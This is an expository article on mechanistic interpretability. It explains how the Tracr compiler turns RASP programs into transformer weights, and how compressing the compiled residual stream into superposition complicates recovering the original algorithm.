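# Recovering compiled algorithms from transformers with superposed residual streams

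## Transformers, the RASP language and the Tracr compiler

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the computation down as an algorithm. Much of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Training sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody writes the algorithm they carry out. A researcher who proposes an explanation of a trained transformer therefore has no known right answer to compare it with. With a compiled transformer, the researcher knows the algorithm in advance, because they first write it as a short program, which a compiler then turns into the weights of a transformer that computes it.

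An interpreter tries to recover a program from the transformer it was compiled into. The interpreter might be a person with a set of tools, a search procedure, or a second neural network trained on many transformers whose programs are known. Its success depends a good deal on how the transformer stores intermediate results. A freshly compiled transformer gives each quantity its own direction in its internal vectors. Trained networks seem to store more quantities than the vectors have dimensions, so the quantities overlap and interfere with one another. This is called superposition. A method that recovers programs from freshly compiled transformers may fail on transformers with superposition, which are more like language models.

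### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single letters, and keeps one vector of numbers for each position. At the start, this vector encodes the token and its position. The transformer then applies alternating attention and feed-forward layers, each of which adds its result to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) follows Elhage and colleagues in treating it as a kind of memory, where early layers write results that later layers read. For a sequence of N tokens and a stream of d dimensions, the contents form a table x with N rows and d columns.

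Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, and two matrices describe what a head does. The first, W_QK, gives a score to every pair of positions, and the head turns the scores into weights:

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)

The entry in row i and column j of A is the weight with which position i (the "query") draws on position j (the "key"). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. The second matrix, W_OV, determines which part of the residual stream the head reads and which dimensions it writes to. The head then adds A x W_OV to the stream, so each position receives a weighted average of something stored at the positions it attends to. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are summed.

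A feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets every negative result to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. With enough hidden units between the two matrices, the layer can approximate practically any function of the vector it receives. Roughly, attention gathers information from elsewhere in the sequence, and the feed-forward layer computes with the resulting vector.

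Features are the quantities a network represents, and researchers usually think of each one as a direction in the residual stream. For example, if a direction stands for "the token here is the letter x", the vector's component along that direction is 1 where the token is an x and 0 elsewhere. When two directions are at right angles, a layer can read one without picking up the other. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than d features has to let some directions overlap.

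### The RASP language

Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, have a natural theoretical counterpart in finite-state automata. Transformers had no comparable counterpart, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Its operations match the parts of a transformer closely enough that writing a RASP program for a task shows that a transformer can represent a solution.

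A RASP program manipulates sequence operations and selectors. A sequence operation, or s-op, is a function that takes the input sequence and returns another sequence of the same length. The two built-in s-ops are *tokens*, which returns the input itself, and *indices*, which returns the positions. For the input "hello", *indices* gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A programmer can combine s-ops item by item with ordinary functions, so adding 1 to *indices* gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A selector is a square table of true and false entries with one row and one column per position. The *select* operation makes a selector from two s-ops and a rule for comparing their values. An entry is true if the rule holds for the values at its two positions.

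The *aggregate* operation takes a selector and an s-op and, for each row of the selector, averages the s-op's values at the selected positions. If the first row selects only the first position, the second row the first two, and the third row all three, then aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. If a row selects exactly one position, *aggregate* returns that position's value unchanged, so a program can also use it to move letters. To reverse a word, for example, the program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end of the sequence, then aggregates *tokens* through that selector. If a row selects nothing, the result is a default value such as 0.

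The last operation, *selector_width*, counts how many positions each row selects. A very short program can use it to solve what Weiss and colleagues call the histogram task, in which the output at each position is the number of times that position's token occurs in the input. The program selects every pair of positions that hold the same token and takes the width. On "hello" it outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, because each l matches itself and the other l, while the other letters match only themselves.

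RASP deliberately omits loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also requires that whether one position selects another depend only on the values at those two positions, because an attention score has the same limit. A program therefore implies an architecture, in which each *aggregate* needs an attention head in a layer after its inputs have been computed, and item-by-item functions go into feed-forward layers. To test whether the implied sizes are enough, Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of those sizes on eight tasks, including reversing, counting, sorting and bracket matching. On seven of the eight, the best trained transformer reached above 99.5% accuracy. The sizes were also fairly tight, since with one layer instead of two, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

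Sorting was an exception. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was close to uniform over the input, and the researchers concluded that the networks had found a different algorithm, which counts how often each token occurs and works out the sorted order from the counts. This is possible because the alphabet is small. Even on reversal, where the second layer's attention matched the program perfectly, the first layer computed the sequence length by some other method. The program a person would write for a task is thus a poor guide to the one a trained transformer carries out, and high accuracy does not show that the two are the same. This is a strong reason to want transformers that have a known algorithm deliberately built in.

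Standard RASP lets every position select every other, but the transformers in most language models use causal attention, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) therefore uses RASP-L, a causal and more restricted variant, and takes the last item of the output sequence as the prediction of the next token. Some programs that are correct in standard RASP fail under causal attention. For example, a program that finds the sequence's length by attending to all of it fails because early positions cannot attend to later ones.

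### The five operations in Tracr

Weiss and colleagues' tool could draw the heads and layers a program needs, but they left deriving the actual weights, especially for the feed-forward layers, outside the scope of their work. Lindner and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built Tracr (short for "transformer compiler for RASP") to do this. It takes a program written in a version of RASP embedded in Python and returns a working decoder-only transformer, the type that language models use.

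Five operations do most of the work in programs for Tracr, and each has a fixed place in the transformer.

| Operation | What it takes | What it returns | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | two sequences and a true/false rule | a selector | the W_QK matrix of an attention head |
| Aggregate | a selector and a sequence | a sequence of averaged or copied values | the W_OV matrix of the same head |
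| SelectorWidth | a selector | a sequence of counts | an attention head followed by a feed-forward layer |
| Map | one sequence and a function | a sequence | a feed-forward layer |
| SequenceMap | two sequences and a function | a sequence | a feed-forward layer |

A function of three or more sequences needs a chain of SequenceMaps. RASP does not strictly need SelectorWidth, since Weiss and colleagues showed how to build it from *select* and *aggregate*, but Tracr uses a dedicated, more efficient construction for it.

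Programs combine these operations in layers. The program library that DeepMind (2022) published with the compiler includes a four-line program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, a Select marks the smaller numbers and a SelectorWidth counts them. For the input 2, 4, 3, 1, the counts are 1, 3, 2, 0, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from zero. A second Select matches each output position with the number whose count equals it, and an Aggregate moves the number there. The compiled transformer uses an attention layer and a feed-forward layer to count, and another attention layer to move the numbers.

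Tracr is stricter than the original RASP language in three respects. One is that the programmer has to say whether the residual stream should encode each variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one direction for each value it can take, with a 1 on the direction of the current value and 0 on the rest (a "one-hot" encoding). A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the vector's length along that direction is the variable's value. Variables are categorical by default, but averaging over positions only makes sense for numbers.

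Second, every input to a compiled transformer must begin with a special start token. A row of a RASP selector may have no true entries, but the weights in a row of softmax attention always add up to 1, so a real head must attend to something. According to DeepMind's documentation for the code, without the start token a row that selects nothing would behave as though it selected everything. The token gives the head a neutral position to attend to instead.

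The remaining restriction is on combining selectors. RASP lets a programmer join selectors with "and" and "or", but an attention head cannot always implement "or". Suppose that each of two selectors gives a score of 1 to the pairs it selects and 0 to the others. Adding the scores gives 2 where both selectors hold, and if the head multiplies all scores by a large number before the softmax, those pairs take practically all the weight. The sum therefore works as an "and". An "or" should give equal weight to pairs that satisfy one selector and pairs that satisfy both, but the softmax nearly eliminates pairs that score 1 when others score 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, no attention matrix can implement "or" when the two selectors depend on separate variables.

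Tracr therefore rejects combined selectors unless their inputs coincide. A programmer can get the same effect by first building a variable whose values are pairs, but two variables with ten values each make a paired variable with a hundred, which needs a hundred directions in a categorical encoding. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this, partly because of the extra directions and partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the model. That match is useful to anyone trying to recover the program from the model. The restrictions have little effect in practice, since Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks after altering a few of them.

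### From program to weights

The histogram program is small enough to follow through the whole compilation. In Tracr's library it reads:

```
same_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, EQ)
hist     = SelectorWidth(same_tok)
```

EQ is the rule "equal to". Suppose the vocabulary consists of the letters h, e, l and o, and an input can have at most five letters.

Tracr first traces the program into a graph in which every operation is a node and arrows show the dependencies between nodes. The graph for the histogram is a chain from *tokens* to *same_tok* to *hist*.

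The compiler then works out the set of values each variable could take. It can do this because the vocabulary and input length are finite and RASP programs are deterministic. For a Map, it applies the function to each possible input value, and for a SequenceMap, to each possible pair. For a count, it lists all integers from 0 to the maximum length, so *hist* gets the values 0 to 5. *hist* can never be 0, because every letter matches itself, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred sets sometimes include such impossible values. The set must include every value that can occur, but extra values only add unused directions, which don't affect the computation.

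Tracr uses these sets to assign a labelled direction to each value of each categorical variable and one to each numerical variable. The histogram program has a direction for each of the four letters, one for the start token, one that always holds the constant 1, and six for the possible counts. Another direction holds the numerical result of the head that does the counting. All these directions are at right angles to one another, and Tracr reserves them in every layer, including those that don't use them.

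Tracr then turns each node into a transformer block, using a library of hand-designed blocks and no training. A Map between categorical variables becomes a lookup matrix that sends the direction of each input value to the direction of the correct output value. The output of a SequenceMap depends on combinations of values, so it uses one hidden unit for each pair of input values. The unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the entries on the two directions, and this is 1 when both entries are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second matrix then looks up the output for that pair. For numerical inputs, the layer sorts the number into narrow ranges and assigns an output to each range. A Select becomes a W_QK matrix with a 1 for every combination of query value and key value that satisfies the rule. In the histogram program the rule is equality, so the part of the matrix that compares letters with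 letters is an identity matrix. With a "less than" rule, the ones would fill a triangle.

After treating the blocks separately, Tracr has to put them in order. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, and a block must come after every block whose result it uses. Finding the smallest transformer that meets these constraints is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses heuristics. It places each node according to the length of the longest path from the input to that node, then merges blocks that can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than it needs. The histogram program fits into one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Another of Lindner and colleagues' examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In that program, the first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing and exist only because the layers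 have to alternate.

All this takes place in Craft, an intermediate notation that Lindner and colleagues liken to assembly language, in which every matrix has labelled rows and columns. In the last step, Tracr merges the parallel blocks, splits W_QK and W_OV into the separate query, key, value and output matrices that standard transformer code expects, and adjusts their shapes. The result is an ordinary set of weight matrices. The labels remain available to the researcher, but the computation does not use them, and an interpreter that receives only the matrices does not have them.

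### The histogram program on "hello"

With the start token in front, "hello" occupies six positions. At the position of the first l, the residual stream after the embedding holds a 1 on the direction for the letter l and a 1 on the constant direction. The head's W_QK matrix compares this position with all six. The two positions that hold an l match and score 1, while h, e and o score 0. For counting, Tracr adds a term to the matrix that makes the start token also score 1 for every query.

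Tracr then multiplies all the scores by 100, so the six scores for the start token, h, e, l, l and o become 100, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 0. The softmax gives each of the three high-scoring tokens a weight of almost exactly 1/3. The other weights are smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so they are effectively zero.

What the head carries over through W_OV is a marker that has the value 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The weighted average of this marker is therefore just the weight on the start token, here 1/3. In general, if a letter has k matches, the head divides its attention equally among k + 1 positions and returns 1/(k + 1). The start token thus turns an operation that can only average into one that can count. (When Tracr wants the start token only as a fallback for rows that select nothing, it gives it a score of 1/2 instead of 1. After the multiplication by 100, any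 real match then outweighs it overwhelmingly.)

The feed-forward layer converts the head's result, x = 1/(k + 1), back into k. Since x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, the layer only has to tell these values apart and doesn't need to compute k = 1/x − 1 by division. The difference between two ReLU units with almost the same threshold is a steep step that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. A step placed between 1/4 and 1/3 minus a step placed between 1/3 and 1/2 is 1 when x is 1/3 and 0 for all the other values. The layer writes that result onto the direction for "count = 2". It does the same for the other counts, and it clears the position of the start token, where a count has no meaning.

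| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching letters, k | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the head, 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Direction set to 1 | count = 1 | count = 1 | count = 2 | count = 2 | count = 1 |

The final unembedding step reads off whichever count direction holds the 1, giving the output 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The possible values of x get closer together as counts grow. The values for one and two matches differ by 1/6, but those for 99 and 100 matches differ by only about 1/10,000, so a compiled model that accepts long inputs needs much finer steps.

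The residual stream contains the variable *tokens* from the beginning and *hist* at the end. In between, it briefly holds the fraction 1/(k + 1), which does not appear in the program. The selector *same_tok* never enters the stream. It exists as the attention pattern and, in the weights, as the identity block inside W_QK. An interpreter with access to the weights could in principle find the equality rule there, but one with only the residual stream would have to infer it by noticing, over many inputs, that the count always equals the number of identical letters.

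### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

A compiled transformer runs the same kind of computation as a trained one, but its weights look very different. Most obviously, almost all of them are zero, because each block uses only the few directions that its operation needs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has no particular tendency to leave weights at zero.

The residual stream is also laid out far more tidily than one would expect in a trained network. Every variable has its own directions, which coincide with the coordinate axes, so each number in the vector is one value of one variable. In the program that computes the fraction of x's, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve belong to the input embedding, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. For the input x, a, c, x, that last dimension holds 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and a person who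 prints out the vectors can follow the algorithm by eye. Lindner and colleagues expect real models to use dimensions more efficiently, reusing them for several features.

Multiplying by 100 makes compiled attention almost perfectly hard, meaning that the selected positions share the weight equally and the others get almost none. Weights in a trained head can take any values in between, and these may carry information that a table of true and false entries could not express. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which most trained transformers use to rescale the vector at each position before a layer reads it. This simplifies matters considerably, because if the length along a direction is supposed to be 1/3, a rescaling that depends on the rest of the vector would change it.

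All of these differences make compiled weights easier to interpret than a language model's. A neural network trained to read compiled weights could do very well by learning patterns specific to Tracr, such as the identity block for equality or the step functions after a count. Its success would then be weak evidence that it could find an algorithm that nobody had laid out so neatly.

### What Tracr is for, and its limits

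Lindner and colleagues offer Tracr as a laboratory for interpretability research. Its main use is to produce test cases. A researcher applies a method for explaining transformers to a compiled model, then compares the explanation with the program. When their paper appeared, Conmy and colleagues had already tested an automatic circuit-finding method in this way, and collections of compiled models have since served as benchmarks. Compiled models can also help evaluate classifier probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a given feature in a network's internal vectors. A probe's success on a trained network is hard to interpret because the feature might be present without being used. In a compiled model, the researcher knows where each feature is and which layers use it, so they can compare the probe's scores when the feature is used and when it is merely present.

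Another proposed use of compiled models is to replace part of a trained transformer with a compiled component that implements a theory of how that part works. If the model still works, that is evidence for the theory. Nanda and colleagues had done something similar by hand for a network that performs modular addition, and performance improved when they substituted their idealised version. Lindner and colleagues also recommend compiled models for studying a single phenomenon in isolation, as they did with superposition by compressing the residual stream of two compiled models. They also recommend them for showing people concretely what transformer algorithms can look like.

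Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that RASP is limited to algorithms that turn one sequence into another with a definite answer at each position. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and known circuits in such models often work by raising some of those probabilities and lowering others, which RASP cannot express. All-or-nothing attention narrows the range of algorithms further. A better compiler could fix some of these limits, but Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model, and they regard a good result on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

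That seems the right way to read such results, though Lindner and colleagues raise one complication. Failure on a compiled model is not decisive, even if compiled models are the easier case, because some methods might depend on properties that training produces and compilation does not. These methods could fail on Tracr's models while working on trained ones. Success needs at least as much care, since a method may exploit the compiled model's tidy layout. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a researcher worried about this can rotate the residual stream so that the features no longer line up with the coordinate axes. Rotation hides the labels from anyone who prints out the numbers, but it leaves every feature at right angles to every other. Making the features overlap, as they seem to in trained networks, requires a residual stream with fewer dimensions.

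## What superposition does to a compiled residual stream

In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so a layer that reads one feature also picks up part of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this interference in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learn to overlap features, as long as few features are active at once.

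Features in Tracr's models don't overlap until researchers compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The amount of damage this causes depends heavily on which features are ever active together.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' toy network compresses a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then reconstructs the list. A matrix W has one row for each feature, and that row is the feature's direction in the short vector. If x is the list of values, the short vector is xW. To read the features back, the network multiplies by the same matrix transposed, which gives xWWᵀ. The entry of WWᵀ for two features is the dot product of their directions, so it shows how strongly one leaks into the reading of the other. (The papers treat vectors as columns and therefore write this table as WᵀW.)

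Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The most even arrangement points the three directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2.

| Active features | Vector | Reading | Reading after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
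| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the reading is right for that feature and wrong by −1/2 for the other two. The toy network's ReLU removes this error. With two active features, the ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as when no feature is active, so no way of reading it can distinguish the two cases.

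How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If each of the three is independently active 5% of the time, about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence in training. When a network with two dimensions was trained on five constantly active features of varying importance, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions, because interference increased the loss more than the extra features reduced it. A transformer's residual stream has no ReLU, so only the layers that read from it can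 remove interference.

### Why the values of one variable can share space

In a compiled model, many features can never be active together, because a categorical variable has exactly one value at each position and so at most one of its directions holds a 1. If the three directions above stand for the three letters of a small alphabet, only the first kind of reading in the table occurs, with 1 for the correct letter and −1/2 for the other two. Five letters would also fit into two dimensions. If their directions are spread evenly around a circle, the reading is 1 for the correct letter and at most 0.31 for any other.

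Features of different variables can interfere with each other, because every variable has a value at every position. Tracr's feed-forward unit for a pair of values, ReLU(a + b − 1), should fire when both features are active. But if the two features are 120 degrees apart and both are active, each reads as 1/2, so the unit computes ReLU(1/2 + 1/2 − 1) = 0 and doesn't fire. Numerical variables are even more vulnerable, because their exact length matters. A running fraction of 1/3 stored at 120 degrees to an active yes/no feature reads as 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

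The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned to use this difference. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, training tended to make those features overlap, preferably with negative dot products. When features usually occurred together, training put them at right angles if there were enough dimensions.

Overlap within a single variable still causes trouble for compiled weights, because Tracr designed them for exact values. Consider the histogram program with an alphabet of three letters. Let the letters overlap at 120 degrees, while the start token and the constant keep dimensions of their own. The counting head multiplies its reading of one position by its reading of another. For two identical letters, the score is

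1 × 1 + (−1/2)(−1/2) + (−1/2)(−1/2) = 3/2,

and for two different letters it is −1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −3/4. Matches still stand out clearly. But the head counts by dividing its attention equally between the matches and the start token, which scores 1. After Tracr's multiplication by 100, the matches score 150 and the start token 100, so the start token gets practically no weight and the count is lost.

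Shortening the three letter directions to about 0.904 of their original length would fix this by bringing the score for a match back to 1, but the adjustment has to be precise. If a match scored 1.01, the multiplication would turn it into 101, and the head would give that match about 2.7 (e) times as much weight as the start token. For a letter that occurs once, the head would then return 0.27 instead of 1/2. The closest value that the feed-forward layer recognises is 1/4, which stands for three matches, so a 1% error in a score can turn a count of one into a count of three.

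### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A residual stream can stop looking like Tracr's for several reasons, and not all of them involve superposition.

| Change | What happens | What remains recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | Every feature gets a new direction, with no loss of dimensions | All features, exactly |
| Dropping features | Features that the program doesn't need disappear | The remaining features, exactly |
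| Storage in superposition | More features remain than there are dimensions | The features approximately, if few are active together |
| Computation in superposition | A layer computes more functions of the features than it has hidden units | The results approximately, if few features are active together |

Feature directions can overlap without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can point 60 degrees apart. Projecting onto either direction then picks up some of the other feature, but a suitable matrix still recovers both exactly. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so no matrix can separate all of them.

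In a compiled model the features are known, so a researcher can measure what has happened to each. If the row for a feature in W has a length near zero, the compression has dropped the feature. If the row has a substantial length, its dot products with the other rows show how much the feature shares. Elhage and colleagues combine the two into a fraction of a dimension for each feature:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

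Here ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1. Each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three fractions add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. When the researchers varied the rarity and importance of features in the toy networks, the features moved abruptly between being absent, sharing dimensions and having a dimension of their own.

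### Changing the basis without changing the model

A change of basis has no effect on what a transformer without layer normalisation computes. Let x be the table of residual stream vectors, one row per position, and let M be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. Replace x with xM everywhere, and adjust the weights as follows:

- W_QK becomes M⁻¹ W_QK (M⁻¹)ᵀ
- W_OV becomes M⁻¹ W_OV M
- the first feed-forward matrix, W₁, becomes M⁻¹ W₁
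- the second feed-forward matrix and its bias, W₂ and b₂, become W₂M and b₂M

The attention scores of the altered model are (xM)(M⁻¹ W_QK (M⁻¹)ᵀ)(xM)ᵀ. Each M cancels with an M⁻¹, which leaves the original scores, x W_QK xᵀ, so the attention pattern A is unchanged. The head adds A(xM)(M⁻¹ W_OV M) = (A x W_OV)M to the stream, which is the original result multiplied by M. In the feed-forward layer, the hidden units receive xM M⁻¹ W₁ = xW₁, as before, and the layer's output is again multiplied by M. Every addition to the stream is therefore multiplied by M, and so is their sum. If the embedding is also multiplied by M and the unembedding by M⁻¹, the two models give identical outputs on every input.

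The individual numbers in a residual stream vector therefore have no fixed meaning. In a freshly compiled model, the first coordinate may stand for the letter x, but applying a random M spreads that letter across all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues say such a space has no privileged basis. An interpreter that relies on particular coordinates would fail on the altered model, even though the algorithm is unchanged and a linear probe could read every feature as well as before.

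The hidden units of the feed-forward layers don't have this freedom, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and mixing the units would change the function. The change of basis leaves the attention patterns and hidden activations unchanged, so an interpreter that relies on them would be unaffected. This argument fails with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its length. An M that stretches some directions more than others changes those lengths, and no fixed matrix can undo the effect after the rescaling.

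### How Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models

Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled programs *frac_prevs*, which computes the running fraction of x's, and *sort_unique*, which sorts distinct numbers. For each program, they trained a D × d matrix W, where D is the number of dimensions in the compiled stream and d is the smaller number they wanted.

The compiled layers stay as they are and still work with all D dimensions. When a layer writes to the residual stream, the model multiplies the result by W, which reduces it to d numbers, and when a layer reads from the stream, the model multiplies by Wᵀ, which expands the d numbers back to D. All layers share the same W, and training changes only W. For *frac_prevs* compressed to six dimensions, W has 14 × 6 = 84 trainable numbers.

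The training minimises the sum of an output loss and a layer loss. The output loss compares the final answers of the compressed and the original model, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The layer loss adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs at every layer:

L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

This term is meant to make the compressed model follow the original algorithm rather than reach the right answers in some other way. Lindner and colleagues gave both terms equal weight and report that other weightings made little difference. Each run lasted 300,000 steps and took one to four hours on two processor cores.

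For *frac_prevs*, W could reduce the stream from 14 dimensions to six with essentially no loss of performance. Below six, performance declined. Lindner and colleagues examined the table of dot products for a version with eight dimensions. The compression had removed the directions for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need to tell apart because it only checks whether a token is an x. The direction for the letter x, the variable *is_x* and the running fraction mostly had dimensions of their own. The directions for the positions in the sequence overlapped with one another, as expected for values of a single variable.

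This small model drops some features, superposes others and represents the rest with almost a full dimension each. A good part of the reduction from 14 dimensions to eight comes from dropping three letters, which involves no superposition. That leaves at most 11 features for the eight dimensions, and the position features share dimensions to make up the difference.

Lindner and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, regardless of what the program needs. Unlike the trained matrix, it did not single out the features that matter for the task. Looking for the directions of greatest variance in a compiled model's activations could therefore miss important variables.

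The directions for the letter x and for *is_x* partly overlapped, a kind of overlap that had not appeared in earlier work on superposition. The two features carry practically the same information, but the model computes *is_x* only in a later layer. Variables in programs often depend on one another in this way, whereas the features in the toy networks were mostly independent, and the networks only had to store them.

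### Whether the compressed model still runs the program

A compressed model can perform well without preserving the original algorithm. Lindner and colleagues therefore compared the compressed and original models layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For *sort_unique*, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8.

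They traced the discrepancy to the variable that holds each number's target position in the sorted list. In the compiled model, each possible target position has its own direction. The compressed model seemed to use just one dimension for all of them, which suggests that it had switched from a categorical to a numerical encoding. An attention head can in principle use a numerical encoding to select the target position. If p is the target position and i is a position in the sequence, the score 2p·i − i² is highest where i equals p, and computing it requires only one number to represent p.

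The switch happened even though training could change only W and the layer loss penalised any departure from the original. Lindner and colleagues call it a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because Tracr's labels for its directions are no longer an exact ground truth. They also see an opportunity, because such discrepancies might reveal which encodings networks naturally tend to use.

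For program recovery, the damage may be smaller than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. The paper's evidence suggests that the compressed model still works out where each number belongs and then moves it there. A decompiler that returned the original sorting program would then be right about the algorithm and wrong only about the encoding of one variable. But cosine similarity cannot distinguish a change of encoding from a change of algorithm, and inspecting a layer's average output does not show how later layers use it. Finding that out would require changing a number's target position inside the network and checking whether the number moves to the new position.

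### Baker's compressed models

Lindner and colleagues did not release their compression code, so Baker (2023) reimplemented the method for *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge. He needed many compressed models to train a decompiler, so he compressed randomly generated programs instead of two chosen ones, halving the number of dimensions each time.

At first he left out the output loss, reasoning that a model that reproduced every layer of the original should also reproduce its answers. But on average the compressed models gave the same outputs as the originals only 70.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, and many never agreed with the original. Replacing the squared differences in the layer loss with absolute differences or cross-entropy made little difference, with agreement at 67.8% and 71.7% respectively.

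Adding the output loss raised agreement to 97.8% and cut the standard deviation to 4.4 points. The table of dot products shows that this happened because W kept the directions that hold the program's final output, which it had discarded with the layer loss alone.

The layer loss could not have protected those directions, because Baker compared each layer's result before W compressed it. A compression error raises the layer loss only if it makes a later layer compute something wrong. No layer reads the final output, so W could delete it without penalty. The low agreement was therefore largely due to the training objective, and it does not show that half the dimensions are too few for these programs.

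Training W was difficult even when the solution was known. Baker took the *sort_unique* program and left the number of dimensions unchanged, so the identity matrix was a perfect solution. He started W at the identity plus some noise, and training removed only part of the noise. He suspected that the compiled model's inputs activate too few directions at a time to give useful training signals for the rest. When he fed in random vectors instead of real tokens, W converged to the identity, but the compressed models' agreement with their originals fell to 61.1%. Using random vectors for the layer loss and real tokens for the output loss gave 87% agreement on average, and more than 60% of the models agreed completely.

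High agreement can also be misleading on random programs. Many of Baker's programs return the same value for every input, so a compressed model can match them perfectly without carrying out any of their steps. He therefore accepted a model into his dataset only if it agreed with the original more than 90% of the time and its loss was at most 0.05. This filter is sensible, but its loss threshold is arbitrary, and models like the compressed *sort_unique* could pass it even though their encoding has changed.

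It is also unclear how much superposition these models contain. Baker measured agreement and loss, but not how many features W dropped or how many it made overlap. Tracr reserves directions for values that never occur and for inputs a program never uses, and a random program may have many of both. Halving the dimensions might remove mostly unused directions in one model and force heavy overlap in another. If a decompiler does worse on such models, superposition is only one possible reason.

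After training, Baker built the compression into the weights. Matrices that read from the stream can absorb the expansion by Wᵀ, and matrices that write to it can absorb the compression by W, just as weights can absorb a change of basis. He checked numerically that the model is equivalent before and after this step. Afterward, the D labelled directions no longer appear in the model, and Tracr's sparse matrices have become dense.

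Even an interpreter that knew W would not recover the original entries. In the three-letter histogram example, the "equal to" rule was originally an identity block, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Once the letters overlap, the connections between them are 3/2 on the diagonal and −3/4 elsewhere, as if the program contained a separate rule about letters that differ. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such apparent connections, which arise only because features share space. They now see them as a central obstacle to explaining a network's circuits in general, rather than just its behaviour on a single input. Recovering a program requires a general explanation, since the program has to hold for every input.

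### Computing on superposed features

In the toy networks with three or five features, superposition only affects storage. A network could also use superposition to compute more functions than it has hidden units. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example with absolute values. The obvious method needs two hidden units per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but their networks learned to share units among features when the features were rare.

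*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies a task closer to a RASP program, which is to compute the "and" of every pair of m yes/no features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and Tracr's method would use one hidden unit for each. The paper constructs a network with a single hidden layer that uses superposition to compute every "and" with fewer hidden units, up to a small error.

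Superposition can compress a model only so far. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, a network that computes m′ features needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. The network can therefore have far fewer neurons than features, but its parameter count has to grow slightly faster than the number of features. These bounds hold up to an unspecified constant factor, so they don't determine how small a particular compiled model can get.

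A theoretical construction does not show whether training would find anything like it. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with a deliberately narrow hidden layer on the all-pairs task. The network learned dense circuits that spread the computation across many connections, whereas each hidden unit in a compiler's output has one identifiable function.

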